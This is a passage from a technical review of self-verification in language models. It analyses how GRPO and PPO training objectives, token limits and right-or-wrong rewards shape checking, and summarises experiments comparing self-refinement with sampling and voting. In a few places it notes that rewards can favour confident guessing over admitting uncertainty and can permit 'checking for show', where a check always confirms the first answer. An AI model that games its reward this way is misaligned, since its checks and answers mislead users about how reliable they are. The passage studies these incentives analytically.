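| Wrong, useless recheck | 400 | −1.73 | −0.0043 |

Among right responses, the short one gets the stronger push per token. Among wrong ones, the long one gets the weaker penalty. To see what this does to the decision to check, suppose that a model can stop after $n$ tokens or first add a useless check of $\ell$ tokens. Let $\bar{A}$ be the average advantage of responses that reach this point. The push towards the check, compared with stopping, is proportional to

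$$\bar{A}\left(\frac{1}{n+\ell} - \frac{1}{n}\right) = -\bar{A}\,\frac{\ell}{n(n+\ell)}.$$

This is negative where the response is more likely to be right than the group average, and positive where it is less likely. GRPO thus favors extra text where the model is probably wrong. A good check would also be most useful there, but the formula applies equally to a check that cannot help.

Liu and colleagues proposed removing the divisions by length and by the standard deviation. They tested the resulting algorithm, Dr. GRPO, on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model. Under both algorithms, responses grew longer as the training reward rose. Under GRPO they kept growing after the reward had begun to level off, while Dr. GRPO limited the growth and made wrong responses much shorter. Part of the growth in response length that other researchers took as a sign of emerging self-reflection may therefore come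 from GRPO's formula. Liu and colleagues also found the division by length in five open-source implementations of PPO, an older algorithm that usually trains a second model to predict the reward.

Fatemi and colleagues accept that training favors long wrong answers but dispute this explanation. They object that a longer response has more terms in the sum as well as a larger divisor, so dividing by length does not simply shrink its loss. That is true of the whole response, but the weight on each token does shrink, and the formula above depends on that weight. Their own explanation is that a negative advantage lowers the probability of the token that ends the response, so the model tends to keep writing. This alone doesn't establish a bias, because the same negative advantage also lowers the probability of continuing in every wrong response that went past a possible stopping point. If continuing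 makes no difference to the answer, the two effects cancel on average unless something like the division by length unbalances them.

Their account of PPO is stronger. PPO usually gives the last token the full effect of the final reward and multiplies that effect by a factor $\lambda$, often 0.95, for each token further back. The total is then about the same for any long response, and averaging it over $T$ tokens gives a loss roughly proportional to

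$$-\frac{R'}{T(1-\lambda)},$$

where $R'$ is the final reward minus the reward that the second model predicted just before the end. When $R'$ is negative, doubling the length halves the average penalty. On this account, responses grow because the training set contains problems that the model keeps getting wrong.

To test this, Fatemi and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on four olympiad problems that it never solved, with a constant reward of −0.5. Longer responses were associated with lower loss. On sets of AIME problems that the model sometimes solved, accuracy rose and responses became shorter. With GRPO, by contrast, responses to unsolvable problems shrank to fewer than 80 tokens. When every response in a group is wrong, all of them have zero advantage, so only the penalty for departing from the original model still influenced training.

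They then used PPO to train two reasoning models further on just eight problems that the models could sometimes solve. The smaller model's average response across four benchmarks fell from 6,848 tokens to 3,119, while average accuracy rose from 57.0% to 58.4%. Accuracy fell by 1 to 3 points on the three mathematics benchmarks but rose by 12.5 points on a multiple-choice science test. Much of the original text was unnecessary, but these results don't show how much of it was checking.

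One explanation implies changing the formula and the other implies changing the training problems, but both could be true of the same training run. Fatemi and colleagues also suggest that useful checking could begin as a by-product of the penalty. A model that keeps writing because of the penalty may occasionally reach the right answer, and the reward then reinforces that response.

### Adding a limit or a price

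Training also limits the number of tokens in each response. In the usual set-up, which Samineni and colleagues describe, a response ends when the model writes an end token or reaches the limit, and it receives a reward of 1 only if it contains the correct answer by then. Suppose checking raises accuracy from 70% to 72% but pushes 5% of responses past the limit before they give an answer. If truncation is equally likely for right and wrong responses, accuracy falls to 0.95 × 72%, or 68.4%, so the model gets more reward on average without checking. Checking raises the average reward only if it truncates fewer than about 2.8% of responses.

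The assumption matters because the model often writes long responses to problems it would have failed anyway. If only a fifth of the truncated responses would have been right, truncation lowers accuracy by 1 point instead of 3.6, to 71%, and the check still increases reward.

Some rewards penalize a missing answer more than a wrong one. For PPO, Fatemi and colleagues gave +1 for a correct boxed answer, −0.5 for a wrong boxed answer and −1 for no boxed answer. If truncation is equally likely for all responses, the check in the example lowers the average reward under this scheme from 0.55 to 0.50, about three times the loss under 0/1 marking.

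A token limit creates no incentive to save tokens below it. A model that would finish at 1,000 tokens under a limit of 8,000 can add a 500-token recheck without losing any reward. The limit discourages checking mainly on long problems, where responses come close to it, and does not discourage useless checks on short ones.

A price per token applies everywhere. If the reward is $R - \kappa|o|$ for a price $\kappa$, a check of $\ell$ tokens that raises accuracy by $\Delta$ is worth making only if

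$$\Delta > \kappa\ell.$$

At $\kappa = 0.0001$, a 150-token check is worthwhile only if it raises accuracy by more than 1.5 points. The example check, which gains 1 point at 60% accuracy, is worthwhile only if it takes fewer than 100 tokens. A developer could set $\kappa$ from real costs. At the $40 per million output tokens mentioned earlier, 150 tokens cost 0.6 cents, so the check must gain more than 0.6 points if a right answer is worth a dollar, or more than 6 points if it is worth ten cents.

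In GRPO, dividing by the standard deviation can cancel the effect of choosing a small length penalty. Suppose that all eight responses are right, four with 200 tokens and four with 300 because they include a recheck. At a per-token penalty of $\kappa = 0.0001$, the rewards are 0.98 and 0.97, and the advantages are +1 and −1. The advantages stay the same if the penalty is one hundred times smaller. So on problems the model always solves, even a tiny penalty strongly discourages checking. This is appropriate for these eight responses, since the rechecks changed nothing, but it may also make the model check less on harder problems, where checking corrects errors.

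Samineni and colleagues make a related criticism of length penalties, which they argue treat a symptom and leave the even split of credit in place. A penalty lowers the reward for every token in a response, so when a long response contains one corrective check and ten useless ones, the model gets no direct information about which to drop.

### Why right-or-wrong marking rewards guessing

A check can be useful without correcting anything, if it shows that the model should not answer. Outcome rewards give no credit for this. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) make this argument in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* about tests that give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Whatever the model believes, at least one possible answer has some chance of being right. Giving that answer has an expected score above zero, so declining to answer is never the best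 choice. Even if a check shows that an answer has only a 30% chance of being right, the model scores higher on average by giving it than by saying "I don't know".

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that benchmarks encourage guessing when they give no credit for admitting uncertainty, as was the case for nine of the ten popular ones it examined. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses the same marking as a training signal, so the argument applies to it at least as directly. However, a trained model may not follow the best strategy of guessing, especially if other parts of its training reward honesty. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini often declined to answer factual questions, although this left its accuracy slightly below that of o4-mini, an older model that answered nearly everything and was wrong more than three quarters of the time.

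The proposed remedy is to tell the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold $t$, and to subtract $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. With confidence $c$, answering has an expected score of

$$c - (1-c)\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is positive exactly when $c > t$. The penalty is 1 point at a threshold of 50%, 3 points at 75% and 9 points at 90%.

The same check can lower a model's score under one reward and raise it under another. Suppose a model is right on 60 of 100 questions, and a check leads it to withhold 32 of the 40 wrong answers and 6 of the 60 right ones. It now gives 54 right answers and 8 wrong ones. Under 0/1 marking, the check lowers the score from 60 to 54. With a 3-point penalty for each wrong answer, the check raises the score from 60 − 120 = −60 to 54 − 24 = +30.

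In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues tested a consistency check on four leading models of late 2025. Each model answered a factual question twice, compared the two answers, and declined to answer if they were inconsistent. Across 4,326 questions, accuracy fell by 3 to 13 percentage points for all four models. GPT-5's right answers fell from 49% to 42%, while its wrong answers fell from 44% to 14%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the check, but one who also subtracted a point for each wrong answer would adopt it. The experiment did not adjust for the extra tokens the check used, so it does not show whether this was the best use of them.

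When Kalai and colleagues stated the marking scheme in the prompt, the models declined to answer more often at higher confidence thresholds but were still badly overconfident. With penalties of 3 or 9 points and no consistency check, all four scored below zero, worse than if they had never answered. These tests used finished models, so they don't show how well a model would learn to use its uncertainty if training applied the same penalties. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that real users rarely state a confidence threshold.

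### The case for outcome rewards

Outcome rewards do favor checks that correct errors, especially on hard problems. At 20% accuracy, the example check gains 7 points instead of 1. GRPO amplifies this effect. If only one response in a group of eight is right, its tokens get an advantage of +2.65, more than four times what they would get if six were right. When a corrective check produces that one right answer, the update strongly reinforces the check.

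The incentive changes as the model improves. In the formula for accuracy after a check, raising the fix rate by 1 point adds $1-p$ points, and lowering the flip rate by 1 point adds $p$. At 20% accuracy, a 1-point improvement in the fix rate therefore helps four times as much as the same improvement in the flip rate, while at 90% the flip rate matters nine times as much. The easiest way to lower the flip rate is never to change an answer. At 90% accuracy, a model could recover the 3.5 points it loses to the example check either by dropping the check or by still writing it and always confirming the first answer. Both earn the same outcome reward, unless the reward penalizes tokens or the check causes truncation. The reward therefore permits checking for show without specifically encouraging it. The training experiments discussed later address what models actually learn.

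The usual alternative to reinforcement learning is imitation, in which a model learns to reproduce correct reasoning traces from an expert, often a stronger model. The model then copies the expert's useless checks along with the useful ones. Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues (2025) prove in *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* that training with rewards can do better than imitation. They use "verification" to mean access to reward labels for the model's responses, not a model checking its own work.

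The reward is 0 at each token until the response reaches a correct solution and 1 at each token from then on, up to a budget of $H$ tokens. With a budget of 1,000, a solution completed at token 235 earns a total of 766, and one completed at token 385 earns 616. A 150-token check before the solution therefore lowers the total by 150, while a check after it has no effect on the total. The reward does not account for the possibility that a later check might spoil the answer.

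The proof assumes that, before training, the model's correct traces vary a lot in length in tokens and that the model has a reasonable chance of producing a trace clearly better than its own average. With $n$ training examples, imitation can then fall short of the best achievable reward by an amount of order $H/\sqrt{n}$, because the examples don't identify which of the many styles of solution is best. Training on rewards falls short by at most about $H/n$. If $n$ grows in proportion to $H$, the shortfall from imitation grows like $\sqrt{H}$, while the shortfall from training on rewards stays roughly constant.

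The largest possible reward is $H$, so a gap of $\sqrt{H}$ becomes a smaller share of it as $H$ grows. This makes the guarantee weaker than it may sound, although on a toy task the measured gap grew even as a share of $H$. On the same task, imitation did better when the traces varied little, partly because the learned verifier that supplied the rewards had become less accurate.

The theorem supports rewards over imitation for using a token budget well, but it doesn't fully apply to ordinary RLVR. The algorithm in the proof trains a verifier and then optimizes against the most pessimistic verifier consistent with the data, which GRPO does not do. More importantly, the algorithm's reward is higher when the model reaches the answer early, while a plain 0/1 reward gives the model no such incentive to choose a short useful check over a long one.

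## Experiments in which a model reviews and rewrites its own answer

In *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) had a model write an answer, then comment on it and rewrite it for up to four rounds. Across seven tasks with GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4, scores averaged about 20 percentage points higher than with a single attempt.

Most of the gain came from open-ended tasks. When GPT-4 wrote replies in a conversation, judges preferred the refined reply in 74.6% of cases and the original in 25.4%. On GSM8K mathematics problems, its accuracy rose only from 92.9% to 93.1%. In 94% of cases, ChatGPT's feedback on its own mathematics was that everything looked good, which left little to rewrite. Gains on mathematics exceeded 5 points only when an outside source identified the wrong answers.

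Reflexion (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) adds a memory. After a failed attempt, the model writes a short note on what went wrong, and the next attempt starts with up to three of these notes in the prompt. Shinn and colleagues reported gains of 22 points on simulated household tasks, 20 points on HotpotQA (questions that draw on several Wikipedia articles) and up to 11 points on Python programming. On HotpotQA, however, a program compared each answer with the correct one, and the model retried only the questions it had got wrong.

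### What happens without the correct answer

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model can correct its answers without being told if they are right. They used GSM8K, HotpotQA and CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. The model answered, reviewed its answer, and then answered again with the review in its prompt, for at most two rounds. In one version, a program stopped the process as soon as the answer was right. In the other, the model had to decide whether to keep its answer. The table gives accuracy in percent.

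| Model and test | First answer | Program stops when right | One unaided review | Two unaided reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 |

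The stopping rule sets the flip rate to zero, so even a worthless review cannot lower accuracy. The rule can also inflate results, as on CommonSenseQA, where each question has five options. If a model guessed again whenever the program rejected its answer, avoiding options it had already tried, two guesses among the four remaining options would fix half of the wrong answers and raise GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.8% to 87.9%. The measured accuracy was 89.7%, so guessing could account for nearly all of the 14-point gain.

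Without the stopping rule, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer on about three quarters of GSM8K problems. When it changed an answer, it went from right to wrong more often than the reverse. Llama-2-70B's accuracy fell from 62.0% to 36.5% after two reviews. Huang and colleagues tried three review prompts on Llama-2 and GPT-4-Turbo, and none raised accuracy, although the best one lowered GPT-4-Turbo's GSM8K score by only half a point.

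Huang and colleagues also found a problem with one of the open-ended results, from a task in which the model had to write a sentence that included 20 to 30 given concepts. Madaan and colleagues had reported that ChatGPT's coverage rose from 44% to 67%, but their review prompt explained the task more fully than their first prompt had. When Huang and colleagues put the full instructions in the first prompt, a single answer covered 81.8% of the concepts, and seven calls of self-correction lowered this to 75.1%.

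Asking a model to review its answer can itself push the model to change it. *Are You Sure?* (Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues, 2023) describes the FlipFlop experiment, in which a simulated user challenged models' answers to classification questions in 67,640 short conversations. The ten models changed 46% of their answers, and accuracy fell by 17 points on average. "Are you sure?" lowered it by 8 points, while "I don't think so, are you sure?" lowered it by 23. GPT-4 changed 30% of its wrong answers and only 10% of its right ones, so it could distinguish between them to some extent. Its accuracy still fell by 6 points, because most of its initial answers were right and changing a wrong answer may produce another wrong one.

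### Finding an error and repairing it

Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, tested finding mistakes and correcting them separately. They collected 2,186 reasoning traces from Google's PaLM 2 on simple tasks such as sorting words alphabetically, and marked the first mistake, if any, in each. Human annotators, who needed no special expertise, agreed almost perfectly about where the mistakes were. GPT-4, the best of five models, found the right step (or correctly reported that there was no mistake) in only 52.9% of traces. Asking for more detailed checks made models report mistakes more often in traces that had none.

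To test whether a model can correct a known mistake, Tyen and colleagues told PaLM 2 where the mistake was in its reasoning. The model discarded that step, generated a different one, and continued from there. This fixed between 18% and 44% of wrong answers, depending on the task. It also made at most 11% of right answers wrong, which was possible because reasoning can contain a mistake and still reach the right answer.

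Finding mistakes was the main bottleneck, according to the paper. The evidence that models can skilfully repair mistakes is weaker than its title suggests, because regenerating a randomly chosen step also fixed 5% to 22% of wrong answers. Roughly a third to a half of the benefit may therefore have come from trying again. Regenerating the step where the mistake occurred still fixed about twice as many wrong answers as regenerating a random step on most tasks, and it spoiled no more right answers on any task.

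### Rewriting compared with more sampling

Most of these experiments compared a reviewed answer with a first answer that had used far fewer tokens. Huang and colleagues made one fairer comparison, using multi-agent debate, in which copies of a model read each other's answers and revise their own. On GSM8K, debate with nine responses scored 83.0%, while a majority vote over nine independent responses scored 88.2%. The two methods may still have used different numbers of tokens.

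Mirzaei (2026), in *Sample More, Reflect Less*, counted every token that each method generated, including critiques and verdicts. The models were versions of Qwen2.5, an open model family, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Each answered 150 questions from GSM8K and 150 from MATH-500, a set of competition problems. Mirzaei tested seven methods:

- one ordinary solution
- a plan followed by a solution
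- Self-Refine with three rounds
- Reflexion as published, which retries only if the model judges its answer wrong
- a forced Reflexion that always retries three times
- best-of-N, with eight samples and the same model choosing among them
- a debate between three copies of the model

Only four of these ran on the 7B model: the ordinary solution, Self-Refine, forced Reflexion and best-of-N.

To compare each method with a majority vote that used the same number of tokens, Mirzaei drew 16 samples per question and calculated the vote's accuracy and token use with anywhere from 1 to 16 of them. Self-Refine, for example, used 1,374 tokens per GSM8K question on the 7B model, enough for between four and six samples.

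This gave 36 comparisons. No method was reliably better than voting at equal compute in any of them, and voting was reliably better in ten. All ten involved Self-Refine, forced Reflexion or best-of-N, which scored below voting in all 18 of their comparisons. Only two differences remain reliable after a stricter correction for running 36 tests at once. On MATH-500, best-of-N scored 14.1 points below voting with the 3B model, and forced Reflexion scored 10.1 points below voting with the 7B model. The table shows the accuracy of the two rewriting methods in percent.

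| Model and test | One ordinary solution | Self-Refine | Vote, same tokens as Self-Refine | Forced Reflexion | Vote, same tokens as Reflexion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 72.0 | 72.0 | 78.3 | 71.3 | 76.3 |
| 1.5B, MATH-500 | 47.3 | 47.3 | 53.6 | 43.3 | 52.3 |
| 3B, GSM8K | 83.3 | 83.3 | 88.1 | 83.3 | 88.6 |
| 3B, MATH-500 | 61.3 | 58.7 | 63.7 | 60.7 | 64.9 |
| 7B, GSM8K | 88.7 | 88.7 | 92.3 | 87.3 | 92.9 |
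| 7B, MATH-500 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 73.0 | 63.3 | 73.5 |

In five of the six settings, Self-Refine had exactly the same accuracy as one ordinary solution but used five or six times as many tokens. It did not lower accuracy on the whole, but using the same tokens for more samples would have raised accuracy by 2 to 6 points. Forced Reflexion slightly lowered accuracy in five settings and also did worse than additional sampling.

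The experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 5 or 6 points, and it used one version of each prompt. It did not count input tokens, which favors the reviewing methods because they reread earlier work. But a cap of 1,024 tokens per call truncated many MATH-500 solutions, which favors voting because a vote needs only some of its samples to finish. Mirzaei repeated the 7B analysis on the 109 MATH-500 questions where every response contained a readable answer. Self-Refine's deficit shrank from 6.3 points to 4.5 and was no longer reliable, and best-of-N moved from 2.4 points behind voting to 2.7 points ahead. The advantage of voting therefore depends partly on the cap. However, those 109 questions are the shorter and easier ones, so this analysis is not clearly better than the original.

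### Choosing an answer compared with counting answers

Mirzaei's cleanest test compares two ways of choosing an answer from the same eight samples, which avoids the problem of matching compute. In best-of-N, the model picks the sample it judges best, while the alternative is to take the most common answer. Taking the most common answer scored higher by 8.0 points on GSM8K and 11.3 on MATH-500 with the 1.5B model, 5.3 and 17.3 with the 3B model, and only 2.0 and 1.3 with the 7B model, where the difference was too small to distinguish from zero.

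The gap between the model's choice and the majority vote closed mainly because the larger model agreed with the majority more often, and the results don't really show that larger models judge better. The model's choice differed from the majority answer on 30 of 150 GSM8K questions at 1.5B, 17 at 3B and 8 at 7B. When exactly one of the two was right, it was the model's choice only 12.5%, 21.4% and 20.0% of the time, respectively. On MATH-500, the figure at 7B was 33.3%. To beat majority voting, the model's choice would have to be right in more than half of these cases.

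In *RTLC* (2026), which used a different task, a model produced ten verdicts on which of two responses was better, then wrote a critique of all ten before deciding. The critique differed from the majority verdict on 24 items and was right on 18 of them. The sample is small, but it suggests that Mirzaei's low override rates may not apply to other models and longer critiques.

### Reviews that change nothing, or repeat the mistake

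In Mirzaei's results, Reflexion as published looked better than the forced version, but the 1.5B model never used it to retry. The model marked its answers correct on all 300 questions, so the method became a single solution followed by a short verdict. It scored 74.0% on GSM8K with 323 tokens, 3.9 points above sampling with the same number of tokens, and none of that gain can be due to reflection. The 3B model retried on 23% of GSM8K questions and 69% of MATH-500 questions. Accuracy alone would not have revealed this difference, so a test of any optional check needs to report how often the check ran.

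A check can also run every time without doing what it appears to do. In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) asked eight models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, to write new questions for the Cognitive Reflection Test. These are trick questions whose obvious answer is wrong, and the models had to avoid copying existing ones. Other models graded the results. When a question failed, the model that wrote it explained the failure, wrote itself advice and tried again.

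The pass rate rose from 23% to 44%. However, of the 567 attempts that failed again, 85% repeated the same type of failure, for example by copying a known question after a warning about copying. Chance alone would have produced a repeat rate of 75%, because a few types of failure were very common.

Weatherhead and colleagues kept every question that had already passed, so the pass rate could not fall. If the models had made a fresh attempt at each failed question with the same 23% chance of success, the pass rate would have reached about 41% without reflection. In line with this, a plain request to replace the failed questions worked about as well as two of the three kinds of written advice. The third kind, an explanation of the failure, did somewhat better. Models marketed for reasoning gained no more than the others.

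### Newer and larger models

A 7B model from 2024 is far weaker than a leading model of late 2026, so the results above could have changed in either direction. A stronger model may find a larger share of its errors, but it also has fewer to find and may already have checked its work in the reasoning trace.

Results on open models are mixed even without comparing token use. Zhang tested 29 open models in 82 combinations of model and task, and revising every answer lowered accuracy in 39 of those combinations. One of the largest gains, 25.5 points for Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, started from an accuracy of 17.4%. The similar Llama3-8B scored 71.0% in the experiments described earlier, so the second pass probably made up for a poor first prompt or a tight token limit. Zhang also tried five wordings of the request to revise on yes/no reading questions, and all five lowered average accuracy across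 11 models.

Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, found more consistent gains with newer models. One of their tasks was a logic problem in which the model must find values that make a formula true, so checking an answer is much easier than finding one. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy on this task rose from 75.6% to 93.6%, as it fixed 74% of its wrong answers and made none of its right ones wrong. Gemini 3 Pro Preview's accuracy rose from 97% to 100%.

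The gains were less reliable where answers are hard to check. On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of very hard expert-written questions, DeepSeek V3.1's accuracy rose from 13.5% to 20.0%, even though it changed 63% of its right answers to wrong ones. Accuracy rose only because so many of its initial answers were wrong, as the break-even formula predicts. At 50% initial accuracy, a check with the same fix and flip rates would lower accuracy sharply.

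Stav and colleagues compared self-correction only with a single answer, so their results don't show whether more sampling would have done better. Meng and Zhang (2026), in *ODSA*, matched costs in dollars per problem. They tested three recent open models on 50 problems from HLE and 50 from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming contest problems, and ran everything three times. Programs can't be put to a majority vote, so on LiveCodeBench they used best-of-N instead, with the same model choosing among the programs. The single answer and the one-round version of Self-Refine cost much less than the other two methods. The table gives accuracy in percent.

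| Test and method | Gemma 4 31B | GPT-OSS-120B | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLE, single answer | 42.7 | 45.3 | 62.0 |
| HLE, one round of Self-Refine | 44.7 | 39.3 | 60.7 |
| HLE, repeated Self-Refine | 54.0 | 44.0 | 64.0 |
| HLE, majority vote at the same cost | 44.7 | 49.3 | 65.3 |
| LiveCodeBench, single answer | 81.3 | 86.7 | 98.7 |
| LiveCodeBench, one round of Self-Refine | 76.0 | 79.3 | 95.3 |
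| LiveCodeBench, repeated Self-Refine | 90.0 | 73.3 | 95.3 |
| LiveCodeBench, best-of-N at a similar cost | 78.7 | 88.0 | 99.3 |

One round of review lowered accuracy in five of the six cases. Repeated review beat the alternative by about 10 points on both tests for Gemma. For the other two models it did worse than the alternative on both tests, by as much as 15 points for GPT-OSS on programming. Each test had 50 problems, so the small differences mean little, but the large ones are hard to attribute to chance. They suggest that Mirzaei's result does not hold for every model, and that model size alone does not determine which method does better, since repeated review beat the alternative for Gemma, with 31 billion parameters, but not for GPT-OSS, with 120 billion.

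Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, also counted the cost of every call. On 60 competition mathematics problems, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 46 with one answer, at 5.1 cents per problem. When it criticized and revised that answer, it solved 48, at 9.6 cents. Two independent answers gave 47, at 9.8 cents, though a vote can do little with only two answers. A second model, Qwen3-Next-80B, went from 31 to 30 with revision. On 100 programming problems, revision left Qwen3-Next at 76, whereas writing two programs and keeping the one that passed more of the public examples raised it to 82, at 3.8 cents per problem instead of 2.5. Differences of one or two problems could easily be due to chance. The strongest model in this test, Claude Opus 5.5, was tested only with single answers, so the results do not show what revision would do for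 a leading model.

Revision's best result against independent attempts using the same number of tokens comes from programming contests. In *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026), a model already trained with reinforcement learning solved about 34% of problems using 60,000 tokens on each. At 160,000 tokens, repeated refinement reached about 49% and independent attempts about 45%, and refinement was ahead at every token budget. Training may partly explain the contrast with Mirzaei's models, which were not trained to revise their answers.

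A better critic may also help. In *Process Supervision via Verbal Critique Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), a separate supervisor model criticized individual steps, so the method is not self-review. At matched compute, it beat five-sample voting by 5.0 points on a science test and 8.3 points on LiveCodeBench, and it also beat critiques of the whole answer from the same supervisor. This agrees with Tyen and colleagues' finding that models are better at using the location of an error than at finding it.

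Majority voting needs answers that a program can compare, and Mirzaei points out that it has no obvious counterpart for a summary or an essay. Self-review therefore has weaker alternatives on such tasks. *Ladders in Chaos* (2026) tested self-review on translation, using an automatic quality score. For a GPT model, two rounds of self-refinement raised the score from 82.2 to 82.9. With 30 drafts and a selector to pick the best, drafts written one after another scored up to 84.2, against 83.8 for independent drafts. The advantage of sequential drafts was smaller for small models. Keeping fewer earlier drafts in the context improved the results and reduced computation.

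## Experiments under a hard limit on tokens

Most of the comparisons so far let each method use as many tokens as it needed and adjusted for the difference afterwards. Under a hard limit, a check can also use up the tokens needed for the answer, so the system returns no answer.

### A pipeline that ran out of tokens

Nolasque and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 mini on 1,000 questions about company financial reports, each of which needed at least two arithmetic operations, under 14 token budgets from 250 to 42,000. The budgets covered input and output, but each input token counted as 0.17 of an output token because input is priced lower. They compared a system that searched for evidence and answered in a single call with a pipeline that called the model to plan the search, then searched, wrote an answer and sent it to a checker. With larger budgets, the pipeline could also write further answers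 if the first one failed, or repair an answer using the checker's findings.

With 250 or 500 tokens, neither system answered any questions correctly. With 1,000, the single call answered 18% correctly and the pipeline 0.1%, or one question. With 1,500, the pipeline led 24.0% to 20.6%. It stayed 3 to 5 points ahead at every larger budget, and at 42,000 tokens it reached about 44%, compared with 40% for the single call.

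Planning caused the collapse at 1,000 tokens. The pipeline averaged 1.01 calls per question at that budget, so it nearly always stopped after the plan and had no answer to check.

Checking can't explain the pipeline's 3.4-point lead at 1,500 tokens either, because that budget allowed only one answer and no repairs. The checker could reject a wrong answer but not replace it. The lead probably came from the plan, which supplied the search terms. The lead was about as large at 42,000 tokens, where the pipeline could make repairs, so checks and repairs may have added little.

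The checker was also a program with fixed rules that tested, for example, whether the numbers in an answer appeared in the cited evidence and whether the arithmetic was consistent. It used no model tokens and was unaffected by the model's misconceptions, so this is not a pure test of self-verification. The single call was also a weak baseline at large budgets, because it could write at most 256 tokens and used the rest of its budget only to read more evidence.

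### Checking an attempt or giving it more room

Dip and colleagues had Qwen3-4B, a small open reasoning model, write and check its own answers. The model first attempted each problem with a limit of 4,096 tokens. The system could then accept the attempt, prompt the model to continue and revise it, or request at least two checks suited to the answer. Revising and checking each required a second call, which could use up to 4,096 more tokens. In the selective versions, a small classifier used the first attempt to determine whether to make the second call. The last alternative was a single attempt with a limit of 8,192 tokens.

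In the table, tokens are the average per problem, including prompts, and flips are a share of all problems.

| Test and method | Accuracy (%) | Tokens | Flips (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, accept first attempt | 59.0 | 4,313 | 0 |
| MATH-500, always continue | 72.0 | 8,007 | 3.6 |
| MATH-500, selectively continue | 73.6 | 7,064 | 1.7 |
| MATH-500, always check | 75.5 | 8,125 | 2.2 |
| MATH-500, selectively check | 76.3 | 7,104 | 1.0 |
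| MATH-500, first limit of 8,192 | 76.0 | 5,124 | 0 |
| GSM8K, accept first attempt | 93.4 | 1,180 | 0 |
| GSM8K, always check | 93.4 | 2,932 | 1.25 |
| GSM8K, selectively check | 94.5 | 1,335 | 0 |
| GSM8K, first limit of 8,192 | 94.5 | 1,157 | 0 |
| CommonsenseQA, accept first attempt | 76.5 | 2,234 | 0 |
| CommonsenseQA, always check | 72.3 | 4,794 | 5.9 |
| CommonsenseQA, vote over five samples | 78.4 | 11,343 | 1.6 |

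On MATH-500, always checking gained 16.5 points for 3,812 extra tokens, or 231 tokens per point. Doubling the token limit on the first attempt gained 17 points for 811 extra tokens, or 48 per point. The selective check scored highest, but its lead of 0.3 points over the longer first attempt could easily be chance, and it used 39% more tokens.

On GSM8K, checking every answer used more than twice as many tokens and did not change accuracy. The selective check ran on 3% of problems and raised accuracy by about one point, but the higher first limit achieved the same gain with fewer tokens. On CommonsenseQA, the check lowered accuracy by about 4 points. Voting raised it by 2 points but used five times as many tokens as a single answer.

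The fix and flip rates below do not appear in the paper but follow from its figures by the conversion explained earlier.

| Test and method | Accuracy before (%) | Fix rate (%) | Flip rate (%) | Break-even accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, always continue | 59.0 | 40.5 | 6.1 | 87 |
| MATH-500, always check | 59.0 | 45.6 | 3.7 | 92 |
| GSM8K, always check | 93.4 | 18.9 | 1.3 | 93 |
| CommonsenseQA, always check | 76.5 | 7.5 | 7.8 | 49 |
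| CommonsenseQA, vote over five samples | 76.5 | 14.7 | 2.0 | 88 |

These rates come from the same accuracy figures as the results, so they are not an independent test of the break-even formula, but they explain why the same prompt had such different effects. On GSM8K, the check spoiled only one right answer in 75, but the model had 14 right answers for every wrong one, and the gains and losses cancelled out. On CommonsenseQA, the check was about as likely to spoil a right answer as to fix a wrong one, so it would have helped only a model that got fewer than half the questions right.

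### Unfinished attempts

Many of the wrong answers on MATH-500 were unfinished. On the first attempt, 45% of responses ran out of tokens at the 4,096-token limit. Dip and colleagues report accuracy separately for truncated and completed attempts.

| Test and state of first attempt | Share of problems (%) | Accuracy without a check (%) | Accuracy when always checked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, truncated | 45.4 | 11.9 | 48.7 |
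| MATH-500, completed | 54.6 | 98.2 | 97.8 |
| GSM8K, truncated | 2.9 | 15.8 | 52.6 |
| GSM8K, completed | 97.1 | 95.7 | 94.6 |

All of the check's benefit came from truncated attempts. On MATH-500, only 5 of the 273 completed attempts were wrong, so the check had almost nothing to fix among them. On GSM8K, the check gained 14 problems among the 38 truncated attempts and lost 14 among the 1,281 completed ones.

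Asking the model to check a truncated attempt mostly gives it a second chance to finish, because it gets its partial solution back along with another 4,096 tokens. The wording of the prompt still made some difference, as the checking prompt reached 48.7% on truncated MATH-500 attempts, compared with 43.0% for the continuation prompt.

The selective check did well mainly because it detected truncated attempts. It ran on 48% of MATH-500 problems, close to the 45% whose attempts were truncated. A much simpler classifier, which used signals such as the token count and whether the attempt had reached its limit, scored 75.9%, compared with 76.3% for the selective check.

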